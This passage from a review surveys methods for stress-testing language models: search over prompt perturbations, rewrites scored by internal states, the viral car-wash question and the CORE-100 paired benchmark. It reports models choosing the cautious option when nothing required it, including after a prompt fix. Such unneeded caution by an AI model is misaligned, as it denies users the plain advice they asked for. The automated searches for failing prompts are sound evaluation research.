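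The example also shows why the number of changes is a poor measure of severity. One more change took the score from 0.87 to 0, and another took it to 0.94. Some of this may be chance, since each score is based on only five replies. A model evenly split between two actions will choose the same one all five times in about 6 percent of cases, and the search reuses the stored replies instead of collecting new ones.

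### What the driving search found

The team searched 20 scenes for each of three small models. A full search tried every setting, while partial searches tried about 60, a quarter of the total. For searches that used diversity as the score, the table gives the average percentage of settings tried at which five replies contained at least three different actions.

| | Full search | Partial, up to seven changes | Partial, up to five changes |
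|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 63 | 61 |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 52 | 51 | 49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 24 | 20 | 20 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search can stand in for a full one, but these figures can also be read as showing that the guided searches mostly did no better than random choice. The full search visits nearly every setting, so its column is roughly what a tester would get by picking settings at random, and a guided search should do better than that.

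In a later version of the paper, Chakraborty and colleagues describe two random baselines for Qwen. One draws at random from the 240 settings, and the other builds a tree with random moves. The guided search visits about 120 settings per scene. Drawing that many at random would find about half of the bad settings, so even a perfect search could find only about twice as many. Tree search is much more useful when the space is too big to enumerate.

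The searches were more informative about what affects each model. In a scene where another car was merging close by, removing positions or speeds made Qwen's replies more varied, while adding noise made them less varied. In another scene, Qwen slowed down regardless of what the prompt left out. The team also tested Qwen on landing a simulated spacecraft. In the scene they analysed, removing the position from the prompt consistently led to worse actions.

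The results of a search depend on its reward, and disagreement among replies is a poor measure of danger. In one setting of the Llama scene above, the prompt called for fast driving and left out positions, accelerations and lanes, but still included the other cars' speeds. All five replies chose to speed up. This is arguably the most alarming result in the scene, but its diversity score is 0, the same as for a model that always makes the right choice.

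The driving reward has a different flaw. It gives credit for speed and penalises collisions one step at a time. In ten test drives, prompts that this reward rated as desirable led to high rewards for Qwen at individual steps, but also to crashes at high speed. A tester using the search to find a safe prompt could therefore have chosen one that leads to crashes.

### Rewriting without looking at the answers

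A search that uses a fixed list of perturbations can find only the prompts those perturbations produce. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, instead let a generator rewrite questions freely. They used 241 questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly in their original form, all from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. An automatic check rejected rewrites that sounded unnatural, changed the task, left out information or hinted at the answer.

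They used a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each stage, in this case four per question. In each of three rounds, the generator wrote up to six new versions of each of the four, and the search scored them and kept the best four. In total, the search scored 25,691 rewrites without checking whether the model answered any of them correctly.

The score predicts failure from three measurements inside the model. The first is the margin by which the model favors the correct answer on the original question. The second is the distance between the model's internal states on the original and on the rewrite at layer 52 of 64, and the third is how much that distance grows by layer 54. Hu and colleagues fitted the score to 2,394 rewrites of 399 other questions and then kept it fixed. The margin is the same for every rewrite of a question, so only the distance and its growth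 could affect which four rewrites were kept.

After the search ended, the team checked the answers.

| Rewrites | Share answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| Low-risk controls | 2.5% |
| First four per question | 12.6% |
| After round 1 | 15.7% |
| After round 2 | 18.1% |
| After round 3 | 20.0% |

The final rewrites failed eight times as often as the controls. That ratio overstates how well the search works, because the controls were rewrites scored as especially safe. Randomly selected rewrites would have been a fairer comparison. The three rounds raised the failure rate from 12.6 to 20 percent, and the gain in the last round was too small to distinguish from chance.

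Some of the failures may also be errors in the test. A rewrite that changes a question's meaning will probably move the model's internal state further than one that preserves it, so the search may favour rewrites that make the original answer wrong. Small shifts in meaning can build up over three rounds of rewriting, and the check for them was automatic.

Hu and colleagues also looked for a new family of perturbations that would work across questions. They grouped the rewrites into 12 clusters by the kind of edit, without using the model's answers, but found no coherent rule. The most promising cluster was only about 1.08 times as common as expected, and the leading clusters either were tied to particular subject matter or mixed together synonyms, clarifications and changes of grammatical voice. Perhaps failures don't depend on the surface form of a rewrite, or perhaps the generator and the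 clustering were too crude to find a pattern. The search produced hundreds of failing prompts but no new family to add to the seven in Golsefid's table.

The change in length barely predicted whether a rewrite would make the model fail. It ranked a failing rewrite above a harmless one 53.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, while the frozen score did so 90.5 percent of the time. This doesn't contradict the experiments with thousands of tokens of padding, because these rewrites were meant to keep the same content. But it suggests that a model can fail on a reworded question that isn't noticeably longer.

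This study is also a clear example of seed selection. Hu and colleagues define a failure as a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, so they discarded every original question the model got wrong. In the older data used to fit the score, Qwen answered 399 of 500 questions correctly, and they excluded the other 101 before analyzing rewrites. The model got about 20 percent of the original questions wrong, while the rewrites of the questions it got right had a failure rate of 8 percent. Many of the 101 errors may reflect missing knowledge, but a search that starts from correct answers can't identify those caused by the wording.

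### Finding a failure is easier than measuring its frequency

A wrong reply to a prompt found by a search proves that the failure can happen, provided someone has checked the correct answer. It is much weaker evidence of how often users will encounter that failure. If each attempt in a search has an independent 5 percent chance of producing a wrong reply, 15 attempts have a 54 percent chance of producing at least one. If the model's replies are partly random, a search could therefore "break" more than half of all questions with changes that have no effect.

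*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents MaSTer, a system that uses one language model to rewrite a maths problem and another to check that the meaning is intact and the target model's answer is wrong. The rewriter is given the results of its earlier attempts. MaSTer runs five sequences of up to three rewrites in parallel and stops at the first failure. Human checkers agreed with the system on 117 of the 120 failures they examined, so most of the failures appear to be genuine.

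MaSTer also starts only from problems the model has solved. With up to 15 rewrites per problem, it found a version that Llama 3 8B failed for 64 percent of grade-school problems. When Hou and colleagues raised the limit to 50 rewrites, that rose to 88 percent. The percentage depends on the number of rewrites allowed as well as on the model, so it makes little sense to read it as an error rate.

As a control, the team asked an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 the original problems as many times as the search had queried it. The model gave at least one wrong answer on 39 percent of them, compared with 62 percent for the search. The comparison is rough, because the control used a temperature of 0.6 and the search figure matches the main experiment, which used zero. Still, many of the problems the model had "solved" were ones it sometimes got wrong even without a rewrite. When the team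 sent each failing rewrite five more times at the higher temperature, the model answered correctly 54 percent of the time. The rewrites probably did make the problems harder, but most of them seem to have made the model answer wrong only some of the time.

Truncation may have inflated this model's result too, because the model reasons at length before it answers and Hou and colleagues capped replies to grade-school problems at 1,024 tokens.

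Even without random sampling, a failure can depend on details unrelated to the rewrite. In a separate experiment on reading-comprehension questions, Hu and colleagues rotated the order of the four answer options. Of the 32 rewrites that made Qwen fail in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. A tester using a different order would have missed many of these failures and might have found others.

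To estimate how often a failure occurs in use, a tester needs a representative sample of the prompts people send, or a way to weight each perturbation by how often it occurs. The original aviation method searched for the most probable route to a collision, but the driving version doesn't account for probability. Losing every car's position counts the same as losing every car's acceleration, even if one sensor fails far more often than the other. Chakraborty and colleagues note that testers could adjust the reward to reflect this.

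A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the model may be robust or the failures may require changes the search can't make. For example, a search that only adds text will never remove the box size from Lena's pencil problem. A search that can remove it still needs a reward that counts a made-up number as a failure. If it rewards only disagreement between answers, a model that invents the same box size every time will pass.

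### Do failures transfer between models?

If prompts that broke one model also broke others, testers could search on a cheap model and reuse the prompts they found. Hou and colleagues tested this with four small models. Each row of the table except the last shows how often the prompts that broke one model also broke the others. The last row gives each model's error rate on the original grade-school problems.

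| Failures found on | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | – | 32% | 22% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68% | – | 34% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 59% | – | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73% | 62% | 40% | – |
| Original problems | 55% | 37% | 24% | 17% |

Prompts that broke the stronger models usually broke the weaker ones too, but the reverse was much rarer. Hou and colleagues suggest that stronger models expose more fundamental difficulties. Based on the last row, a simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that weak models get many problems wrong anyway. Prompts found to break Llama 3.2 1B broke the other models about as often as ordinary problems did. However, these prompts came from problems that the weakest model had solved, which are probably easier than average, so the rewriting may have had some effect that the comparison hides.

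On their project page, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2026) also doubt that one model can stand in for another, because each had its own driving traits. Even transfer between scenes depended on the model. Prompt settings chosen from the searched scenes clearly affected how consistent Qwen was in new scenes, but had less effect on Llama and Dolphin, which were often inconsistent anyway.

A method of predicting failures may transfer between models better than the failing prompts themselves. When Hu and colleagues applied the score fitted on Qwen3-32B to Gemma 4 31B, it ranked a failing rewrite above a harmless one 90 percent of the time. The score fitted on Gemma did so 94 percent of the time on Qwen. But they had used each model's own failures to choose which of its layers to measure. With layers at the same relative depth in both models, the figures fell to 81 percent on Gemma and 89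 percent on Qwen.

### What a search costs

MaSTer needed 4 to 12 queries on average to find a failure, depending on the model and the problem set. It also runs the rewriter and the checker, and the whole process took about 30 to 60 seconds per problem on four consumer graphics cards. Covering all 240 driving settings in 20 scenes takes 24,000 replies, which Chakraborty and colleagues priced at $95 with Claude Sonnet 4 in September 2025. Doubling the number of on-off changes would make full coverage far more expensive, and a guided search should then start to save money.

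Hu and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internal states, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It also saves little computation, because scoring a rewrite means running the model through 54 of its 64 layers, and running the remaining ten would produce the answer. Someone who only wants failing prompts could more simply run all the layers and check all 25,691 answers. Keeping the answers hidden made sense for Hu and colleagues because they wanted to know whether a model's internal state can predict a failure.

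## Experiments with short questions that models get wrong

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The question spread quickly. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), it drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

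Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published four days after the post, describes a larger test with no system prompt and a forced choice between walking and driving. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose driving. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, five chose driving every time, 15 did so sometimes, and 33 never did. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. People did better than most of the models, with 71.5 percent of 10,000 choosing driving when given the same options.

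The question is 18 words long and takes one step of reasoning, so neither compounding errors nor diluted attention can explain the failure. It also lacks the usual kind of distractor, since distance normally matters when someone decides whether to walk or drive. Distance doesn't matter here because the car has to be at the car wash, which the question leaves unsaid. A tester who uses this question as a seed will see the failure at severity level 0.

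Even a correct answer doesn't show that a model identified the problem. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the first try, with the explanation that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It gave much the same explanation on the next ten tries but chose walking every time.

### How distance outweighs the hidden requirement

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly models lean one way or the other. They used seven models with freely downloadable weights, which let them read the probability of each possible next word. After the question they inserted the start of an answer, "Final:", and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

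s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive score means the model favours walking. If a model gives walking nine times the probability of driving, its score is ln 9, or about 2.2. The model writes no text, so the score involves no randomness. The score also shows how far a model is from changing its answer.

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1 for walking) to +13.8 (about a million to 1). The exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which scored −2.4, or about 11 to 1 in favour of driving.

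The team then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If the hidden requirement determined the decision, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance, because the car has to be at the car wash however close it is.

| Model | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash: first favours driving at | Coffee: first favours driving at |
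|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

Six models switched from recommending walking to recommending driving at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Beyond their switching points they gave the right answer, but apparently because the walk was long.

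On average, the requirement lowered the score by between 2.0 and 10.1 compared with the coffee trip, which multiplied the odds of driving by between 7 and 24,000. The odds account of short prompts assumes this kind of shift. Even the largest shift, in Qwen3-4B, wasn't enough to make driving the likelier choice at short distances, because the model's initial preference for walking was so strong.

Li and colleagues conclude that the requirement shifts the decision curve by a roughly constant amount but doesn't govern it. Their evidence that the shift is constant is fairly weak, because it relies on the correlation between the two curves, which was at least 0.80 for every model here and in two similar scenarios. Correlation ignores steepness, so it could be perfect even if one curve fell ten times as fast as the other. For example, Qwen3-4B's curves are 13.9 apart at 10 metres, well above their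 average gap of 10.1. The evidence that the requirement doesn't govern the decision is much better, since six models changed their answer with distance when they shouldn't have.

GPT-OSS-120B's results are harder to interpret. It favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, which Li and colleagues attribute to a weak preference for walking in general. Its score still fell as the distance grew, which they take as a sign that its answers were based on distance. But a person who knows that the car must be there might also feel surer about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres. The model leaned slightly towards walking to a tyre shop 10 metres away to replace a flat tyre, but that scenario is a poor test because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and the team's own benchmark lists it as an example of something one can't do.

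The score may also not predict what this model writes. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving only once in ten tries. The score leaves out any reasoning the model would normally write before it answers, and that reasoning may have led it away from the right choice. The two tests also used different wording and distances, so this explanation is only a guess.

### From one question to a hundred pairs

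A single viral question could be a fluke, so Li and colleagues wrote a benchmark to find out how widely the problem occurs. It has 500 prompts, including 142 basic questions with a hidden requirement, and they ran it on 14 models. They later built CORE-100, a smaller and much more careful benchmark, and ran it on ten models. Both cover five kinds of requirement, and the table shows how often the models respected each kind.

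| Hidden requirement | Example | 500-prompt benchmark | CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% | 99.6% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% |

Requirements that something be present, such as the car at a car wash, were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models in the larger benchmark. This may be because the wrong option looks feasible. A person can easily walk to a car wash, whereas carrying a sofa home is obviously impractical.

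The larger benchmark also varied how strongly a misleading detail suggested the wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 70.0 to 76.1 to 84.3 percent as the detail became weaker. This fits the distance results, but it doesn't show that the models got better at identifying the requirement. In one weak version the car wash is two miles away, so a model that didn't account for the car would probably still give the correct answer, which is to drive.

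To check for this, the benchmark included 141 rewritten questions without the hidden requirement. For example, the person goes to the car wash to buy a gift card, so walking is the better answer. Average accuracy on these was 73.9 percent, about ten points lower than on the questions with a requirement. But the rewrites changed too much else. They differed in length from the originals by about ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the team audited were close enough to count as minimal pairs.

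CORE-100 fixes this by using true minimal pairs. In one pair, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. Five trained raters judged every version of every question. The team kept a pair only if at least four raters agreed on the answer to each version and two auditors confirmed that nothing else relevant had changed. This left 100 of the 141 candidates. In July 2026, the team asked each model each question seven times, with two answer options.

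The models averaged 73 percent on presence, but their scores varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met these requirements every time, GPT-5.4 did so in 47 percent of trials, and Llama 4 Scout in 28 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 100 percent on the other four kinds, so all its errors involved presence. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose driving only 46 percent of the time on average. Only 16 of the 100 pairs involve presence, so the figures for single models are rough, but the pooled gap of 25 percentage points between presence and the other kinds (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 33) is too large to be chance.

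### When the right answer is only a habit

A model that answers "drive" whenever a question mentions a car will get the car-wash question right every time without using any information about where the car is. Researchers can detect this by asking a second question that also mentions a car, but in which walking is fine, and checking whether the answer changes.

This is paired scoring. Let pA be the share of trials in which a model picks the option that the requirement demands, such as driving, when the requirement applies. Let pR be the share in which it picks that same option after the edit has removed the requirement. Li and colleagues call the difference selectivity:

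S = pA − pR

A hypothetical model X answers "drive" in 95 percent of trials when the car has to be there and in 90 percent when it doesn't. For model Y, the rates are 85 and 15 percent. X looks ten points better on the original question alone. But selectivity, the difference between the two rates, is 0.05 for X and 0.70 for Y, so X's answer barely depends on whether the car has to be there. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that always gives the same answer would score 0.

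Here are the real results for five of the ten models and for the human raters.

| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |

All ten models chose the cautious option unnecessarily more often than they missed a real requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement, but it drops from first to fourth under paired scoring. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the raters, and the raters' score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to decide which questions to keep.

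Selectivity counts both kinds of error equally, which is debatable. Driving a lamp across town wastes a little petrol, while walking to the car wash defeats the purpose of the trip. Someone who wants practical advice could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek R1, even though Opus scores lower.

Habit also can't explain most of the correct answers to presence questions. In those pairs, the models chose the cautious option 19 percent of the time when nothing called for it. If that rate measures the habit, then habit explains at most about 19 of the 73 points.

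Paired scoring matters most when judging fixes. Li and colleagues told models to list the conditions necessary for the user's goal before answering. On the 500-prompt benchmark, this raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten tries from 65.8 to 74.8 percent. On CORE-100, GPT-5.4's accuracy stayed about the same when a requirement applied, but the model chose the cautious option 4.9 points more often when none did. Another instruction told models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then chose the cautious option 31 points more often when it was unnecessary, while its accuracy on the ordinary questions hardly changed. A tester who used only questions with a hidden requirement would have missed this harm.

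Models can also make this mistake when grading answers. When the team gave GPT-5.4 a description of the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the requirement no longer applied. It graded everything correctly when the rubric contained only the question, the correct answer and the reply.

### What one added clause does

CORE-100 also contains a small test of adding clauses to questions. One version of each question includes a clause that states the requirement without giving the answer, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. A control version has an irrelevant clause of about the same length in the same place, for example that the couch has a light grey cover.

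| Accuracy | No added clause | Irrelevant clause | Requirement stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 80.6% | 96.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 86.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 87.9% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 90.4% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |

Stating the requirement raised accuracy by up to 16 points compared with adding the irrelevant clause. The weakest models gained the most, and the best ones had almost no room to improve. The irrelevant clause changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points in any model.

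This is roughly what the odds account predicts. A tester who added only irrelevant clauses would conclude that Llama 4 Scout is robust.

The team added the clauses only to questions where the requirement applied, so the gains lack the paired evidence that the team required in the rest of the study. The team also tested only one irrelevant clause, which was about something dull. A longer string of details, or details that prompt the model to use them, might do more harm.

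### When the extra details invite a calculation

A study from July 2026 suggests that they do. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same puzzle but tests much more detailed questions. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work, like the impossible premises in Golsefid's study. In one, a worker must move 300 kilograms of sand in an ordinary open funnel, though the sand would run straight out of it. The request gives the funnel's dimensions, the load limit, the worker's walking rate and the price per trip, then asks for the number of trips and the total cost.

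A model passes if it points out the problem early and declines to do the calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8 percent, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30 percent. The pass mark is strict, because a model can notice the problem and still fail. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed it early but helped anyway in 13.5 percent of cases and, judging by the published figures, noticed it late in about another 12 percent. In total, it spotted the problem about 80 percent of the time.

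These failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They rewrote questions repeatedly and kept the ones that made strong models fail. They tested questions on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro during this process, and all four also appear in the results. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote and judged candidate questions, so its first place is hard to interpret.

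The questions contain six numbers on average, and models did worse on questions with more numbers in all four categories of the benchmark. This need not contradict the finding that the clause added in CORE-100 was harmless. A grey cover gives a model nothing to calculate, whereas a load limit and a price per trip look like inputs to a sum. The two studies also made different comparisons. Li and colleagues added a clause to the same question, while Wu and colleagues compared different questions with more or fewer numbers. Questions with many numbers could be harder for other reasons, and only adding numbers to a fixed question would show whether the numbers themselves make it harder.

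Wu and colleagues argue that models know the relevant facts but fail to use them. They took cases in which four models had noticed the problem and helped anyway, and asked the models directly whether the underlying idea was possible. The models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time. That rate is less surprising given that the team chose cases in which the models had already shown that they knew. The experiment doesn't cover replies in which a model never mentioned the problem.

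The pass rate of one model, GLM-5.1, rose from 25.9 to 57.4 percent when the prompt included a short instruction to check feasibility first. But the benchmark has no matching questions in which the plan would work, so it can't show whether the instruction also makes the model reject good plans. Paired scoring is meant to detect this problem.

### Has publicity spoiled the car-wash question?

A model can get a famous puzzle right because it has already seen the answer. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says that the question no longer works because it is on Reddit and models have learned it. Danilevsky offers no test of this, but it is plausible. Opper, the company behind Wunderlich's test, collects answers to the question on a web page, and one model's reply there mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test.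 Models that search the web can therefore find the answer even if they never saw it in training.

Publicity can't explain the five perfect scores in February, because Wunderlich published them four days after the original post, too soon for a developer to have trained a model on the discussion. Correct answers from later models are much weaker evidence, since those models could have been trained on it. Even so, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the question ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the system prompt.

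The best way to avoid contamination is to ask new questions with the same structure. CORE-100 does this, and it leaves out the best-known car-wash scenario from the larger benchmark, which failed the human checks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the presence questions right, so they have probably learned more than the answer to the viral puzzle. GPT-5.4 scored 47 percent, which shows that a leading developer's model could still fail such questions in July 2026, five months after the puzzle went viral. Comparing each model's accuracy on the famous question with its accuracy on new ones would test for contamination directly, since a large gap would suggest memorisation.

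The newest models in these studies are from spring 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in CORE-100 and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in SaliTrap. The best of them do so well on presence questions that newer models may well have solved this kind, but that would be little evidence of how they do on other short questions.

Reasoning helps some models but does not always solve the problem. Wunderlich's results only partly support the claim by Chris Hay, another researcher IBM interviewed, that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. Grok 4.1 got 8 out of 10 with reasoning and 0 without. But Kimi K2 Thinking got only 2 out of 10, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, got all 10.

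### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A model can also get a short question wrong when the question leaves nothing out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether a wrong answer means that the model never learned the fact or that it learned it but failed to retrieve it.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test whether a model has stored this fact, the team gives it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. These passages have a median length of 100 words and never contain the answer. To test recall, the team asks about the same fact in short questions with no passage.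 Two of them ask for the bassist, and two give his name and ask for the band.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts by this measure. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without reasoning, and 11 to 12 percent even with it.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable replies are correct. It counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of the two questions with a passage, but as knowing the fact only if it passes all four short questions. Suppose a model had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each question, with or without the passage. It would appear to have stored 99 percent of the facts but to know only 66 percent, which is close to the published result. The scoring has a smaller effect than this in practice, because a model that fails one question about a fact will often fail the others.

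Other results are harder to explain this way. The team compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the obscure facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3 percent of the obscure ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points. The scoring rules were the same for both groups, but a strict test will magnify any difference in difficulty, so the two gaps aren't perfectly comparable.

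The direction of the question also mattered. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts when the questions ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text, and 74 percent when they ran in reverse. When the team offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

Rewording the questions, however, had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. A tester who only paraphrased these short questions would have concluded that the models were robust and learned nothing about the facts the models couldn't retrieve. Adding a relevant passage revealed that the models had stored those facts.

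As with the useful clause in CORE-100, the longer prompt is easier. But the passage is a much less realistic addition. It comes almost word for word from a page that the models probably saw in training, and someone who could supply it would usually have the answer in front of them. The experiment is good evidence about why models fail on short factual questions, but it offers little guidance on how users should write them.

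Reasoning is a more practical remedy. In models trained to reason before answering, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. It helped much less with facts they hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model can write down related facts as it reasons, which then help it find the one it needs. The model may therefore be lengthening the short prompt itself. In their summary of the work, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) point out that reasoning requires extra computation and that it is unclear how to tell when a model should use it.

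### Short questions and short answers

People sometimes confuse the failures above with the effects of asking for a brief reply. Using its 2025 benchmark Phare, the AI-testing company Giskard found that instructions to answer concisely made most of the tested models more likely to state falsehoods. In the worst cases, their resistance to making things up fell by about 20 percent.

The likely reason is that correcting a mistake takes space. If someone asks a model to explain briefly why Japan won the Second World War, a good reply first has to reject the premise. A model asked for a short answer may accept the premise instead.

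A prompt of any length can come with a limit on the length of the reply. A request to summarise a forty-page contract in one sentence has a long input and a short output, while the car-wash question has a short input and no limit on the reply. Some tests combine a short prompt with a limit on the reply. Calderon and colleagues told models to give only the answer, both with and without the Wikipedia passage, so the brevity of the reply alone can't explain the difference between those conditions. A tester can separate the effect of a short prompt from that of a short reply by asking the same short question with and without the limit.

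## Experiments that vary how much the prompt says

Adding one clause to a CORE-100 question made it easier, but adding text or instructions to other prompts made models fail. To predict which will happen, a tester has to keep the task the same and try both adding and removing detail about it in the prompt. Few experiments do this, and the two that compare short and long prompts most directly both use the car-wash question.

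### Ten lines and sixty lines

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, works on InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. When Jo asked it the car-wash question, it answered "drive", while other chatbots answered "walk". InterviewMate's system prompt had several layers, and in February 2026 Jo tested which of them led to the different answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version of the question in which the car wash is 100 metres away.

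| System prompt | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role | 0 |
| Role and profile | 6 |
| Role and framework | 17 |
| Role, framework and profile | 19 |
| Role, framework, profile and notes | 20 |

The role tells the model to act as an expert adviser. The framework, called STAR, comes from job interviews and has the model describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The profile says who the user is, what car they drive and that it is in the driveway. The notes add background, such as a recent road trip.

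Jo thinks the framework works because of its "task" step. In all 17 correct replies with the role and framework, the model described a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong replies, the task was about the person. A model generates each word based on the words before it, so a task about the car makes "drive" a natural answer, while a task about the person leads to "walk". This is plausible, but a model that had already identified the requirement would also write a task about the car. Supplying the task line for the model, once about the car and once about the person, would show which explanation is right.

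Jo attributes 85 percentage points to the framework, another 10 to the profile and the last 5 to the notes. The 85 points are far too many to be chance, but the 10 points represent only two extra correct answers, and the 5 points only one. If two prompts were equally good, a gap as large as 17 correct answers against 20 would still occur about 23 percent of the time.

By March, InterviewMate's system prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, and InterviewMate now wrongly answered "walk", although the prompt still contained the framework. For *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only the ten-line prompt containing the role and framework, the model was right 20 times out of 20, and 100 times out of 100 in a longer run. With InterviewMate's full prompt, it was right 0 times out of 20 for one user profile and 6 times out of 20 for another.

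Jo's explanation is that the long prompt makes the model state its conclusion first. A model that reasons before it answers can use that reasoning in its answer, but reasoning that comes afterward may only justify what the model has already written. Jo attributes the early conclusion to instructions such as "Lead with specifics, not generalities". In one reply, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, concluded that the car has to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive.

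That reply came from a separate manual test, and the main results suggest it was unusual. Jo also counted the replies that mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash. None did with the first profile, and 5 of the 14 unsuccessful replies did with the second. In 29 of the 34 failures, the model apparently never identified the requirement, even after answering.

The cause could still be that the model commits to "walk" early and only defends it in the rest of the reply. But the long prompt differs from the short one in other ways. It casts the model as a candidate in a job interview and recommends 30 to 60 words for most answers, which is hardly enough for four steps of reasoning. Deleting these lines one at a time would show which of them matters. Jo proposes a related test, moving the framework to different places in the prompt, but has not run it.

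Twenty trials are enough to show that 0 and 20 correct answers differ by more than chance. The bigger problem is that both studies use a single question and neither uses paired scoring, so a system prompt that merely made Claude answer "drive" regardless of the question would get full marks.

The second study also has no run without a system prompt, so we can't tell whether the ten-line prompt helped. Sonnet 4.6 may get the question right without it. Together, the two studies don't establish that accuracy rises from 0 to 100 percent as the prompt grows and then collapses, because the rise and the collapse come from different models and Jo tested nothing between 10 and 60 lines.

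### Prompts that never state the task

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, though with older and smaller models. Its minimal prompts, in a style that dates from GPT-3, present a text without saying what to do with it. Its instruction prompts name the task and list the allowed answers. The team wrote or collected ten versions of each kind to measure how much accuracy depended on the wording.

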